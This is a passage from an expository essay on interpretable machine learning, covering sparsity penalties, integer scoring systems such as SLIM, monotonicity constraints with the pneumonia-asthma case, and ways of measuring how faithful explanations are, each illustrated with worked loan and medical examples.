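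The lasso and the count penalty select the same features here, but the largest weight is 2.5 times the middle one under the count penalty and about 3.6 times under the lasso, so someone reading the weights would judge the features' relative importance differently. When features are correlated, the effect of the lasso is harder to predict. Ryan Tibshirani notes that an individual lasso weight can even be larger than in an unpenalised model with the same features, although the sum of the absolute weights is always smaller.

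The lasso's main advantage is that it is easy to compute. Its objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the minimum. Penalties of the form Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ produce zeros only when p ≤ 1 and are convex only when p ≥ 1, so p = 1 is the only value that gives both properties.

The count penalty is not convex, and finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets. According to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), statisticians believed for many years that the problem was unsolvable beyond thirty-odd features. A common shortcut is forward stepwise selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.

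The best subset would not always be the better choice, even if it could be computed instantly. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) reports that the lasso predicts better than the best subset when the data are noisy and worse when the signal is strong.

### Why units matter to the lasso

The absolute-value penalty depends on the units of the features. The loan formula gives income and debts in thousands of pounds, so its absolute weights add up to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. With income in pounds, the weight on income would be 0.001 and the sum 6.001, while with income in millions of pounds, the weight would be 1,000 and the sum 1,006. All three versions give every applicant the same score and have three non-zero weights, so the count penalty is the same for each. The lasso would penalise the weight on income heavily if income were in millions of pounds, but hardly at all if it were in pounds.

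The University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* makes the same point about metres and kilometres and recommends normalising the features before training. The usual method is to subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation.

Normalising removes the dependence on units, but the modeller still has to choose a method. Suppose that a past bankruptcy and home ownership each change the true score by 5 points, and that 1% of applicants have been bankrupt while 50% own a home. The standard deviations of these yes-or-no features are about 0.1 and 0.5, so the normalised weights are just under 0.5 for bankruptcy and 2.5 for home ownership. If the features are uncorrelated, a lasso that shrinks each normalised weight by 0.5 removes bankruptcy and reduces the weight of home ownership to 2, even though both change the score equally for an applicant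 they apply to.

Larsson and Wallin (2024) show that the size of a yes-or-no feature's lasso weight depends directly on how unbalanced the feature is, and that the effect varies with the type of normalisation. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) notes that dividing by a feature's range or by its largest absolute value is sensitive to outliers. A feature may therefore be missing from a lasso model because of how the modeller prepared the data.

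### Small scoring systems

Doctors often use scoring systems, which are linear models with few features and small whole-number weights, or points. The CHADS₂ score for stroke risk gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or over, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The estimated risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six. A panel of experts chose the items and the points. The points in SAPS II, a score for intensive-care patients, instead come from a regression whose weights were multiplied by ten and rounded. Rounding can make a model less accurate, and the result doesn't show how much better another set of small whole numbers would have been.

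Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, search for the points directly. Their method, SLIM, minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + C₀‖w‖₀ + ε Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where each weight must be a whole number in a set range, such as −10 to 10. C₀ is the most training accuracy that the method will give up to remove one feature. If C₀ is 0.01, a feature stays only if it improves accuracy by at least one percentage point. The number ε is so small that it only breaks ties, for example by preferring x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁ + 2x₂, which makes the same predictions.

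SLIM is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each feature has a variable αⱼ that is 1 if the model uses the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint −10αⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ 10αⱼ forces the feature's weight wⱼ to zero whenever αⱼ is zero. The αⱼ add up to the number of features used, so the designer can limit the model to five features by adding the constraint Σⱼ αⱼ ≤ 5. Other constraints can allow the model to include hypertension only if it also includes stroke. Standard software solves such problems by repeatedly splitting the possible solutions into groups and discarding any group that provably can't contain the best one.

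Ustun and Rudin tested SLIM with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, using records of 1,922 patients with 33 yes-or-no features. The doctors wanted a screening score for obstructive sleep apnoea that used at most five features, raised false alarms for at most 20% of healthy patients, and did not contradict known risk factors. After an hour of computation, SLIM produced this score, which predicts apnoea if the total is above 1:

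| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

In cross-validation, which tests models on patients left out of their training, SLIM detected 61.4% of apnoea cases with a false-alarm rate of 20.9%. The best lasso model that met the doctors' requirements had three features and detected 29.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.6%. These results are not directly comparable, since a model that raises fewer alarms will usually detect fewer cases. But Ustun and Rudin also compared the methods at matching false-alarm rates, and SLIM did better at every rate they compared. The lasso needed at least eight features to detect as many cases. This is good evidence that the count penalty can produce a better small model than the lasso, though it comes from only one dataset.

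Ustun and Rudin suggest that people come to understand a score like this by working through examples. The doctors in the project did this and arrived at a simple rule. For a man, the score predicts apnoea if he is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. For a woman, it predicts apnoea if her body mass index is at least 40 and she either is 60 or over or has hypertension.

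The rule for men matches the model's published points, but the rule for women does not. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the model predicts apnoea, but the rule does not. The correct rule predicts apnoea for women with at least two of the following: age 60 or over, hypertension, and a body mass index of at least 40. The model was small enough for people to restate in words, but the published restatement still contained an error.

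SLIM gives only a yes or no, but *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) extends the approach to scores that estimate a probability, as CHADS₂ does. The new method, RiskSLIM, keeps the count penalty and the small whole numbers but replaces the share of misclassified cases with the logistic loss, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities.

The new problem is also NP-hard, and the standard algorithm can stall. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it had only a poor solution after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's algorithm found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours. If the software proves that a five-feature score is the best possible, and that score is not accurate enough on the training data, the designer knows that the requirements are too strict and that a better algorithm would not help.

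### Miller's limit

The usual reason for wanting few parts is that human memory is limited. Ustun and Rudin cite the psychologist George Miller for the claim that people can handle only seven "cognitive entities" at once, give or take two. In his 1956 essay, Miller discussed tasks such as repeating a list immediately after hearing it. He measured memory in chunks, which are groups of elements that a person recognises as one thing. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to a young child, but one to an adult who recognises them as the year the Second World War ended.

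The limit therefore can't be converted directly into a number of features. Two of the five rows in the apnoea score concern body mass index, so a doctor may have only four things to remember. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that expertise affects what people can treat as a single chunk. For example, a clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while someone without medical training has to remember them separately.

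Miller's limit applies to what people hold in their heads, but a printed scorecard stays in front of them. A doctor who adds up ten rows needs to remember only the running total. Memory matters more when someone reasons about the model without the scorecard, for example to work out which patients it will miss. Seven features may then be too many, because people are very poor at estimating the association between three or more variables, according to research that Ustun and Rudin also cite.

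A cap of seven features is thus a rule of thumb only loosely connected to Miller's work. The sleep doctors had a more direct reason for their limit of five, since they wanted other doctors to be able to understand the model quickly. Experiments are needed to test whether smaller models do help people in this way.

### When counts are hard to compare

Ustun and Rudin also trained two models on the same data to tell benign breast tumours from malignant ones. One is a score with two features. The user multiplies a rating of cell size by four and a rating of the cell nuclei by two, adds the results and compares the total with 17. The other is a table of eight rules, each true if a rating is at least 3, and the prediction depends on whether at least five are true. The score is four times as sparse, but the table requires only counting. Their error rates on new cases were similar, at 3.4% and 4.8%,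 so accuracy gives little reason to choose one over the other. A user who wants to avoid multiplication could reasonably prefer the table, even though it is less sparse.

Comparing models whose parts are of different kinds is harder still. In their comparison of methods for sleep apnoea, Ustun and Rudin reported "model size" in a single column, counting coefficients for linear models, leaves for trees and rules for rule-based models. This is convenient, but nothing shows that a leaf is as easy to understand as a coefficient.

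The same difficulty arises with Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. Suppose that one lender's model uses three features, while another's compares each applicant with three past borrowers, each described by 20 details. The models are the same size if each borrower counts as one part, but the prototype model is 20 times as large if each detail counts. A loan officer might remember each borrower as a single familiar case, and then a count of 60 would greatly overstate how hard the model is to understand. The number of features that a prototype should count as depends on how loan officers think, so nobody can calculate it from the models alone.

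A simple count can even favour the model that is harder to understand, such as the one-test tree built on a statistical index. A model with three features, each a mixture of 20 measurements, has a lower count than a model with ten familiar features such as age, income and rent. Counting the original measurements instead would reverse this ranking, but it would also penalise body mass index, which combines height and weight, even though doctors probably find it easier to use than either measurement alone. Any count that separates body mass index from an obscure mixture must depend on what the reader already knows.

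Ustun and Rudin's framework allows for this to some extent, because the penalty C₀ can differ between features. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.05 for each obscure feature and 0.01 for each familiar one. The total penalty is then 0.15 for the three obscure features and 0.10 for the ten familiar ones, so the framework selects the larger model if the two are equally accurate. The comparison is automatic once the designer has set the penalties, but setting them requires judgements about people, which a researcher could base on tests of which features users understand.

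Models can also be too sparse to be credible. Ustun and Rudin report the view that very sparse models oversimplify complicated problems. A pathologist who rates nine properties of a tumour may distrust a score that uses only two of them.

This distrust may rest on a misunderstanding. If the nine ratings tend to rise and fall together, two can carry most of the information, so a model may omit the other seven even though they are medically relevant, and adding them might not make it more accurate. But the pathologist's objection could also be sound. A score based on two features can't flag an unusual tumour whose only warning sign is one of the other seven, even if its average error rate is low. The pathologist therefore has a reason to ask for more features even when they barely improve accuracy.

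### Short formulas and mechanisms

Scientists who use machine learning to find equations often equate interpretability with sparsity. A well-known method, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), takes a library of possible terms and looks for an equation that fits the data with only a few of them. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 works on discovering equations and found that all of them linked interpretability to sparsity. Only two also linked it to mechanism, meaning the physical reason an equation holds. They argue that someone can read a short equation and still not understand the mechanism.

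They ask the reader to imagine fitting an equation to measurements of a beam that is fixed at one end and pushed at the other:

u = aF − bF²

where F is the force, u is how far the end moves, and a and b are positive numbers. An engineer will recognise aF as ordinary elastic bending and −bF² as the stiffening that occurs when the beam bends a long way. The engineer will also see that the formula must fail at large forces, because beyond F = a/2b it implies that pushing harder moves the beam less. Now let F be hours of study and u a test result relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the two terms represent, or whether the downturn is an error. Rowan and Doostan conclude that the engineer's understanding came from prior knowledge, and that the formula itself added little to it.

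Another of their examples is a hypothetical equation for a substance carried in a fluid. Three of its terms represent known processes: the flow carries the substance, and the substance spreads out and reacts. The fourth term multiplies the concentration by the size of its gradient. It is short, and the equation may predict well, but the term corresponds to no process that the scientist knows. They contrast this with a real formula from another paper for the energy stored in a stretched material. That formula is full of nested exponentials and is hard to take in, but its role is clear because it relates deformation to stored energy.

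Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that in the physical sciences, a learned model is interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles or is an empirical component of a model derived that way. The definition does not mention sparsity. By this standard, Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which papers in the field often cite as an example of interpretable discovery, were not interpretable when he published them. Kepler did not know why they held, and they became interpretable only when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity about 70 years later.

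The argument succeeds against the claim that sparsity guarantees understanding, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. The proposed definition is less convincing. Rowan and Doostan accept that, under this definition, the stored-energy formula would be interpretable even if it were a full neural network, whose behaviour nobody could work out by reading it. They also accept that newly discovered basic principles could not be interpretable, because nothing more basic would exist to derive them from. It seems better to distinguish between knowing what a formula does and knowing why it holds. Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. A reader can work out that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to complete an orbit, since 4³ = 64 = 8². Kepler's contemporaries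 could use the law and check it against observations without any theory of gravity.

Rowan and Doostan defend sparsity on other grounds. A short equation may later turn out to follow from known principles, as Kepler's laws did, but they see little hope of deriving the long chain of operations in a neural network. Sparsity therefore makes later understanding more likely, though it doesn't show how to reach it. They doubt this helps with purely empirical relationships, such as how a particular material stretches, because scientists measure these instead of deriving them.

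The loan formula is also purely empirical, since there are no laws of repayment to derive its weights from. Even so, it is short enough that a loan officer can look at its three weights and check that higher debts and more late payments lower the score, as they should.

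## Monotonicity

A loan officer who checks that higher debts never raise an applicant's score is checking for monotonicity. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, define the property for one feature at a time. A model f is monotonically increasing in feature j if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever xⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ and xₖ = x′ₖ for every other feature k

Here x and x′ are any two cases. If f(x) ≤ f(x′) instead, the model is monotonically decreasing in that feature. The definition allows equality, so a model that ignores a feature still counts as monotone in it.

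If a model is increasing in several features, its output can't fall when some of them rise and none falls. The loan formula is increasing in income and decreasing in debts and late payments, so an applicant with a higher income, lower debts and fewer late payments than another can't get a lower score. Monotonicity alone isn't enough to rank two applicants when one has both a higher income and higher debts.

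The small loan tree is monotone in income and in debts. It is not monotone in late payments, because a second one turns some refusals into approvals but turns an approval into a refusal for an applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000. Some algorithms minimise the number of non-monotone features during training.

### How designers enforce it

In a linear model, the designer only has to limit the signs of the weights. In the loan formula, the weight on income must be zero or more, and the weights on debts and late payments must be zero or less. Ustun and Rudin point out that without such limits, many linear models have signs that contradict what experts believe, because the features are correlated. If a single weight would otherwise have the wrong sign, the limit normally sets it to zero, and the feature drops out of the model.

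Another approach is to correct the outputs. Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default at four rising levels of debt as 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. The two middle values are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression replaces these estimates with the non-decreasing sequence that has the smallest total squared difference from them. If each level has the same number of borrowers, it averages the middle pair, giving 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. The squared changes total 0.005, compared with 0.01 for raising 0.20 to 0.30. If the second level had three times as many borrowers as the third, the shared value would be 0.275.

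The correction is the same whether or not the dip is due to chance. With 100 borrowers at each level, the difference between 30 defaults and 20 could easily be chance. If the same default rates came from 10,000 borrowers at each level, the risk would almost certainly be lower at the third level, and the correction would remove that real difference from the figures.

Isotonic regression is fast for one feature. With several features, many pairs of cases have no required order, and Gupta and colleagues report that computing time generally grows with the fourth power of the number of cases.

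Trees with a single test are easy to make monotone, but in a deeper tree the algorithm has to compare every pair of leaves. Early methods pruned the branches that broke monotonicity, or trained many trees on random parts of the data and kept one that happened to be monotone. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, need a faster check. The XGBoost library applies one at each split. If predicted risk must never fall as debts rise, the algorithm rejects any split on debts that would give the high-debt side the lower value. If it accepts a split with values of 0.10 and 0.30, it keeps all later leaves on the low-debt side at or below the midpoint, 0.20, and all those on the high-debt side at or above it. Later splits on other features then can't reverse the order. Because each tree is monotone, their sum is also monotone.

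Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Google, use a lattice, which is a table of the model's outputs at regularly spaced inputs. The model interpolates between the entries. One of their examples has two features, each running from 0 to 1:

| | Second feature = 0 | Second feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First feature = 0** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **First feature = 1** | 1 | 0.4 |

The output never falls from the top row to the bottom row, so the function is increasing in the first feature. It is not monotone in the second, because moving right raises the output in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. Gupta and colleagues prove that comparing neighbouring entries is enough to determine whether the function is monotone for every input in between, so the training algorithm can include these comparisons as constraints.

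Gupta and colleagues tested the method on deciding whether two listings describe the same business, requiring the model's output to rise with seven measures of similarity. The lattice was right on 81.9% of test pairs with the constraints and 81.4% without them. A random forest, which combines many unconstrained trees, reached 81.2%, and a linear model 66.6%. The constraints probably helped by stopping the model from fitting noise in the training set of 8,000 pairs. But the engineers already expected or wanted monotone behaviour in the problems chosen, so the result only shows that the constraints need not reduce accuracy when they are true.

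A neural network is monotone if all its weights are zero or more and each unit's output rises with its input. As *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) explains, raising any input then can't lower the values in any later layer. The simplest networks of this kind are too rigid, since one with positive weights and a single hidden layer can't represent some monotone functions of only two features. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reviews the alternatives. Some methods penalise violations during training, which discourages them but doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Others train an ordinary network and then use integer programming to verify that it is monotone.

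Recent designs combine the guarantee with more flexibility. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) adapt a type of network in which every connection has its own learned curve, which a reader can plot. They build each curve from a series of coefficients, each larger than the last by an exponential, which is always positive, so the curves rise whatever values training produces. On standard tests, the network roughly matched the best earlier monotone network at predicting loan defaults (65.49% against 65.47%) and was slightly worse at predicting heart disease (89.6% against 91.3%). *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) combines maxima and minima of monotone parts and proves that the resulting networks are monotone and can approximate a broad class of monotone functions.

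Monotone models can be so large that nobody would read them in full, even when each entry is easy to read. For example, a lattice with two values for each of 16 features has 65,536 entries, and making it monotone in all 16 takes 524,288 comparisons.

### Direction and familiarity

Monotonicity can be counted as interpretability partly because a reader can state the direction of each feature's effect without knowing the rest of the model. This is impossible for late payments in the loan tree, where the direction depends on income and debts. Monotonicity also lets people infer other decisions from a single one. If a monotone model approves someone with an income of £40,000, debts of £12,000 and one late payment, it will also approve anyone with at least that income, no more debt and no more than one late payment. This holds even if the model is a network with millions of weights. The reader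 still doesn't know the size of any effect, such as whether an extra £5,000 of income makes up for another late payment.

A related idea applies to the order of rules instead of the direction of features. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe falling rule lists, in which the user applies if-then rules from the top and the estimated risk falls with each rule. A doctor can see that patients who match an earlier rule are at higher risk. A softer version penalises violations of the order instead of forbidding them, which suits noisy data better.

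The other common reason is that monotone models agree with what experts already believe. Ustun and Rudin list monotonicity, along with sparsity, among the qualities that make a model interpretable, and say its purpose is to match the views of domain experts. They also cite Stefan Rüping's warning that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. Rüping's example is "rhinoceroses can fly", a sentence people understand even though they don't believe it.

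The example separates understanding from belief, and the loan formula can do the same. If the lender reversed every sign, the score would be debts + 5 × late payments − income. This model is monotone in all three features, and its directions are just as easy to state, but any loan officer would reject it. Monotonicity as defined above therefore supports only the first reason, because agreement with experts depends on which directions the designer chooses.

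Whether a model's agreement with experts should count towards its interpretability depends on what interpretability means. Ustun and Rudin's definition includes how likely people are to use a model in a given field, and experts rarely use a model that contradicts them. If interpretability instead means knowing what a model does, agreement is a poor sign of it, because an expert who sees the expected directions may assume the rest of the model is as expected too.

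### Evidence on acceptance

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, tested whether experts prefer monotone rules. They used patient records to learn rules that detect early dementia from memory tests, age, sex and education. Without constraints, the learned rules sometimes counted wrong answers as evidence of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

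Pazzani and colleagues then barred the algorithm from using any condition in the wrong direction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without. Unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of them in the wrong direction. Some of these came from chance patterns in small groups of patients. In other cases, several conditions were about equally informative, so the algorithm could replace a strange one with a sensible one without losing accuracy.

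Two neurologists rated 32 of the lists from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them in screening patients. Half of the 32 were learned with the constraints.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| First neurologist | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The ratings were also more closely related to the number of violations than to the length of the list. For the second neurologist, the correlation was 0.62 in magnitude for violations and only 0.02 for the number of conditions. Sparsity therefore barely predicted what this expert would accept, although all the lists were short.

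This evidence is weak because it comes from two people, one of whom had worked on the project for about a year and knew it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The other still gave the constrained lists an average score below 3 out of 10. A later study by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001), added a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing on average to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

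The neurologists' willingness to use a rule is an opinion about it, and does not show that they could predict its output any better. As a check, Pazzani and colleagues also reversed all the constraints, so that the algorithm could only use conditions in the wrong direction, and accuracy fell to 88.1%. They did not report expert ratings of these reversed rules. If the neurologists had disliked them as much as the unconstrained rules, that would have suggested that the neurologists cared about the expected direction and not about consistency.

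A later experiment supports the suspicion that experts reward agreement with what they already know, although it did not involve monotone models. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students explanations of invented image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a fidelity score. For chest X-rays, the doctors' willingness to recommend a classifier tended to depend on whether the highlighted area matched medical knowledge, while the students' tended to depend on the fidelity score. Not all the students' results were statistically significant.

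Han and colleagues also taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students then judged the explanations by their agreement with what they had just learned, as the doctors had with X-rays. The effect therefore doesn't require medical expertise, only some knowledge to compare the explanation with. The samples were small and the fidelity scores deliberately extreme, but the results suggest that an expert's approval of a monotone model may be weak evidence that the expert has understood it.

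### When the data go the other way

Pazzani and colleagues would tolerate violations if accuracy required them, and accepted that violations might even lead to new insights. Both possibilities arise in a model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015) trained on records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. The model predicts the risk of death by adding up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each curve separately.

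The curve for body temperature is roughly U-shaped, so no monotone curve can represent it. Risk is low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below that range, and much higher above 40.5°C. Suppose 5% of patients are cold and have a 25% risk of death, while 90% have a normal temperature and a 10% risk. A constraint that risk must never fall as temperature rises would pool the two groups and give both a risk of about 11%, greatly underestimating the risk to cold patients.

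The designer could instead replace temperature with two features, degrees above normal and degrees below normal, and require risk to rise with each. The direction of each feature's effect is then still known, but the model has an extra feature, and the designer must know the temperature at which risk stops falling and starts rising.

The heart-rate curve has a stranger shape. Risk is high between 10 and 30 beats a minute and between 125 and 200, but low at zero, the value recorded for 91% of patients. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for every patient whose heart rate they considered normal. The odd shape revealed this recording practice, which a monotone curve might have hidden.

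In the best-known case, a research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated outside hospital. One method produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

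Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

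Caruana and colleagues' additive model reproduced the asthma effect two decades later. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. A user can repair the model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data.

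A monotonicity constraint would have prevented the asthma effect, but it would not have fully fixed the model. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its term was already monotone, but in the wrong direction. Requiring asthma never to lower the predicted risk would probably set its effect to zero. The model would treat patients with asthma like everyone else, although Caruana and colleagues say that their risk is much higher without hospital care. The records can't show how much higher, because these patients usually received that care. A correlated feature, such as wheezing, might also take over part of the effect.

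The constraint would also hide what the data show. A doctor who saw a flat line for asthma could not tell whether asthma made no difference to survival or the constraint had removed a difference. Nobody would have had a reason to ask about intensive care, or to look for the same problem in chest pain and lung disease.

Constraints have the advantage of working even when nobody has noticed the problem. A designer who had required every known risk factor to raise the risk would have blocked all three effects, even in a network nobody could inspect. But constraints cover only the features someone thought to constrain, and Caruana and colleagues worried that a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. It seems best to train the model without constraints first, investigate where it contradicts the experts, and only then decide which directions to impose.

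The right decision also depends on the model's use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) enforced monotonicity to correct the model's risk estimates for patients over 100, but described the original model as correct for insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients with asthma will die given the care they usually receive, and the lower risk is accurate for that purpose. But a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know the risk without it.

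### Monotone attributions

Some papers use "monotonicity" for a different property, which belongs to a feature attribution instead of a model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, ask whether the features with larger scores are also the ones that matter more to the output. They define

monotonicity = ρ(|a|, e), where eᵢ = ∫ ℓ(y\*, fᵢ(xᵢ)) p(xᵢ) dxᵢ

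Here |a| lists the absolute values of the attribution scores, and y\* is the model's output for the case. The function fᵢ gives the output as feature i varies and the other features stay fixed, p describes how common each value is, and ℓ measures the error. So eᵢ is the average error from predicting the output without knowing feature i. Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares the two rankings. It equals 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

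The applicant in the earlier example, who was refused a loan with a score of 5, had Shapley values for income, debts and late payments with absolute values of 5, 2 and 10. Suppose the standard deviations among applicants are £15,000 for income, £10,000 for debts and 1 for late payments, and ℓ is the squared error. For income, the average error is the variance plus the squared distance between this applicant's income and the average, or 15² + 5² = 250.

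| Feature | Size of attribution | Average error without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 15² + 5² = 250 |
| Debts | 2 | 10² + 2² = 104 |
| Late payments | 10 | 5² × (1² + 2²) = 125 |

Income is first in one ranking and late payments is first in the other, so these two features each differ by one rank. For three features without ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0²)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. This score is only middling, even though the loan formula is monotone in every feature and the Shapley values are exact. Shapley values compare the applicant with the average, whereas this measure also takes account of how much each feature varies. The measure reflects one idea of fidelity, so an attribution based on another idea can fail it even when calculated correctly.

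Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on a known formula with six inputs, two of which had no effect. Attributions based on the plain gradient scored 0.99, those from the integrated gradients method scored 0.59, and random ones scored 0.12. On a news excerpt, with a network that sorts news by topic, integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient, at 0.20 versus 0.00. One case of each kind is too few to establish which method is better in general. An earlier measure by Arya and colleagues, also called monotonicity, uses the drop in the predicted probability instead of the average error, so scores on the two measures are not comparable.

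## Fidelity, stability and other computed criteria

Fidelity is perfect when a model is its own explanation, as the loan formula is. Researchers have to estimate the fidelity of explanations of an opaque model, and there are many methods for this.

### Agreement between a surrogate and its model

A surrogate gives outputs of its own, which a program can compare with those of the original model. Suppose the lender uses a neural network and trains a small tree to imitate it. If the two give the same decision on 88 of 100 new applicants, the tree's fidelity is 0.88. In general,

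fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases)

where f is the network and g is the tree. The formula takes no account of whether the applicants really repaid, so a tree that copies the network's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

A fidelity score of 0.88 may be only slightly better than a trivial rule's. If the network approves 85 of the 100 applicants, a rule that approves everyone has a fidelity of 0.85. A surrogate can also match the network's outputs without using the same features. If income and rent rise together, a tree that tests only rent can agree with a network that uses only income.

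When the output is a number, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found a case where R² was misleading. They applied LIME to a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote part of a twelfth-century Bible, and checked the result against the tree's rules. With the original features, LIME ranked the features in those rules highest and gave them the right signs, but R² was only 0.13. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a value far outside the data, LIME got signs wrong, yet R² rose to 0.39.

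### Deletion and insertion tests

A feature attribution gives scores, not an output that can be compared with the model's, so researchers test it by changing the features and checking whether the model's output changes as the scores imply. In a deletion test, they remove features in order of importance, usually by replacing each with a neutral value such as its average, and record the output after each step.

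The refused loan applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and three late payments. The Shapley values are 10 for late payments, 5 for income and 2 for debts, ignoring signs. Replacing each feature with the average (£35,000, £8,000 and one late payment) changes the applicant's score as follows:

| Features replaced | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
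| One | 15 (late payments) | 7 (debts) |
| Two | 20 (income) | 12 (income) |
| Three | 22 (debts) | 22 (late payments) |

The usual summary is the average change over all steps, including step zero:

deletion score = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the case after k replacements, L is the number of steps, and f measures the model's support for the output. A low loan score supports refusal, so f is the loan score with its sign reversed. Removing the most important features first gives (0 + 10 + 15 + 17)/4 = 10.5. The opposite order gives 6.5, which is the score an attribution would get if it wrongly ranked debts first and late payments last. Some researchers report the difference between the two scores, which is 4 here.

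An insertion test instead starts from the average applicant, who scores 22, and restores the real values in order of importance. The score falls to 12, 7 and then 5, and a good explanation makes it fall quickly.

Both tests depend only on the order of the features. Attribution scores of 100, 1 and 0.5 would do as well as 10, 5 and 2, although they greatly exaggerate the role of late payments. A measure called infidelity also checks the sizes:

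infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random change to the inputs, φ·I is the change in output that the attribution φ predicts, and E is the average over many such changes. Lower infidelity is better. If φ lists the weights of the loan formula, every prediction is exact and the infidelity is zero.

Deletion scores also depend on things other than fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that widely used tests of this kind measure a blend of correctness, compactness and completeness. Suppose two models each have ten features and an output of 10. In one model a single feature contributes all 10 points, while in the other each feature contributes 1. Exact attributions would get a deletion score of about 9.1 for the first model and 5 for the second. Neither explanation contains an error, so the difference reflects how concentrated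 each model's reasoning is.

### Why fidelity has no direct measurement

All these tests are indirect because researchers have no correct explanation to compare a method's explanation with. They need an explanation of a neural network because they don't know how it reaches its outputs. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that most real datasets come without correct explanations.

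Removing features also creates unnatural inputs, as sensitivity analysis often does. If an applicant earns £200,000 and owes £150,000, replacing only the income with the average produces someone who earns £35,000 and owes £150,000. The network's output may then change because this combination is unusual rather than because income is important.

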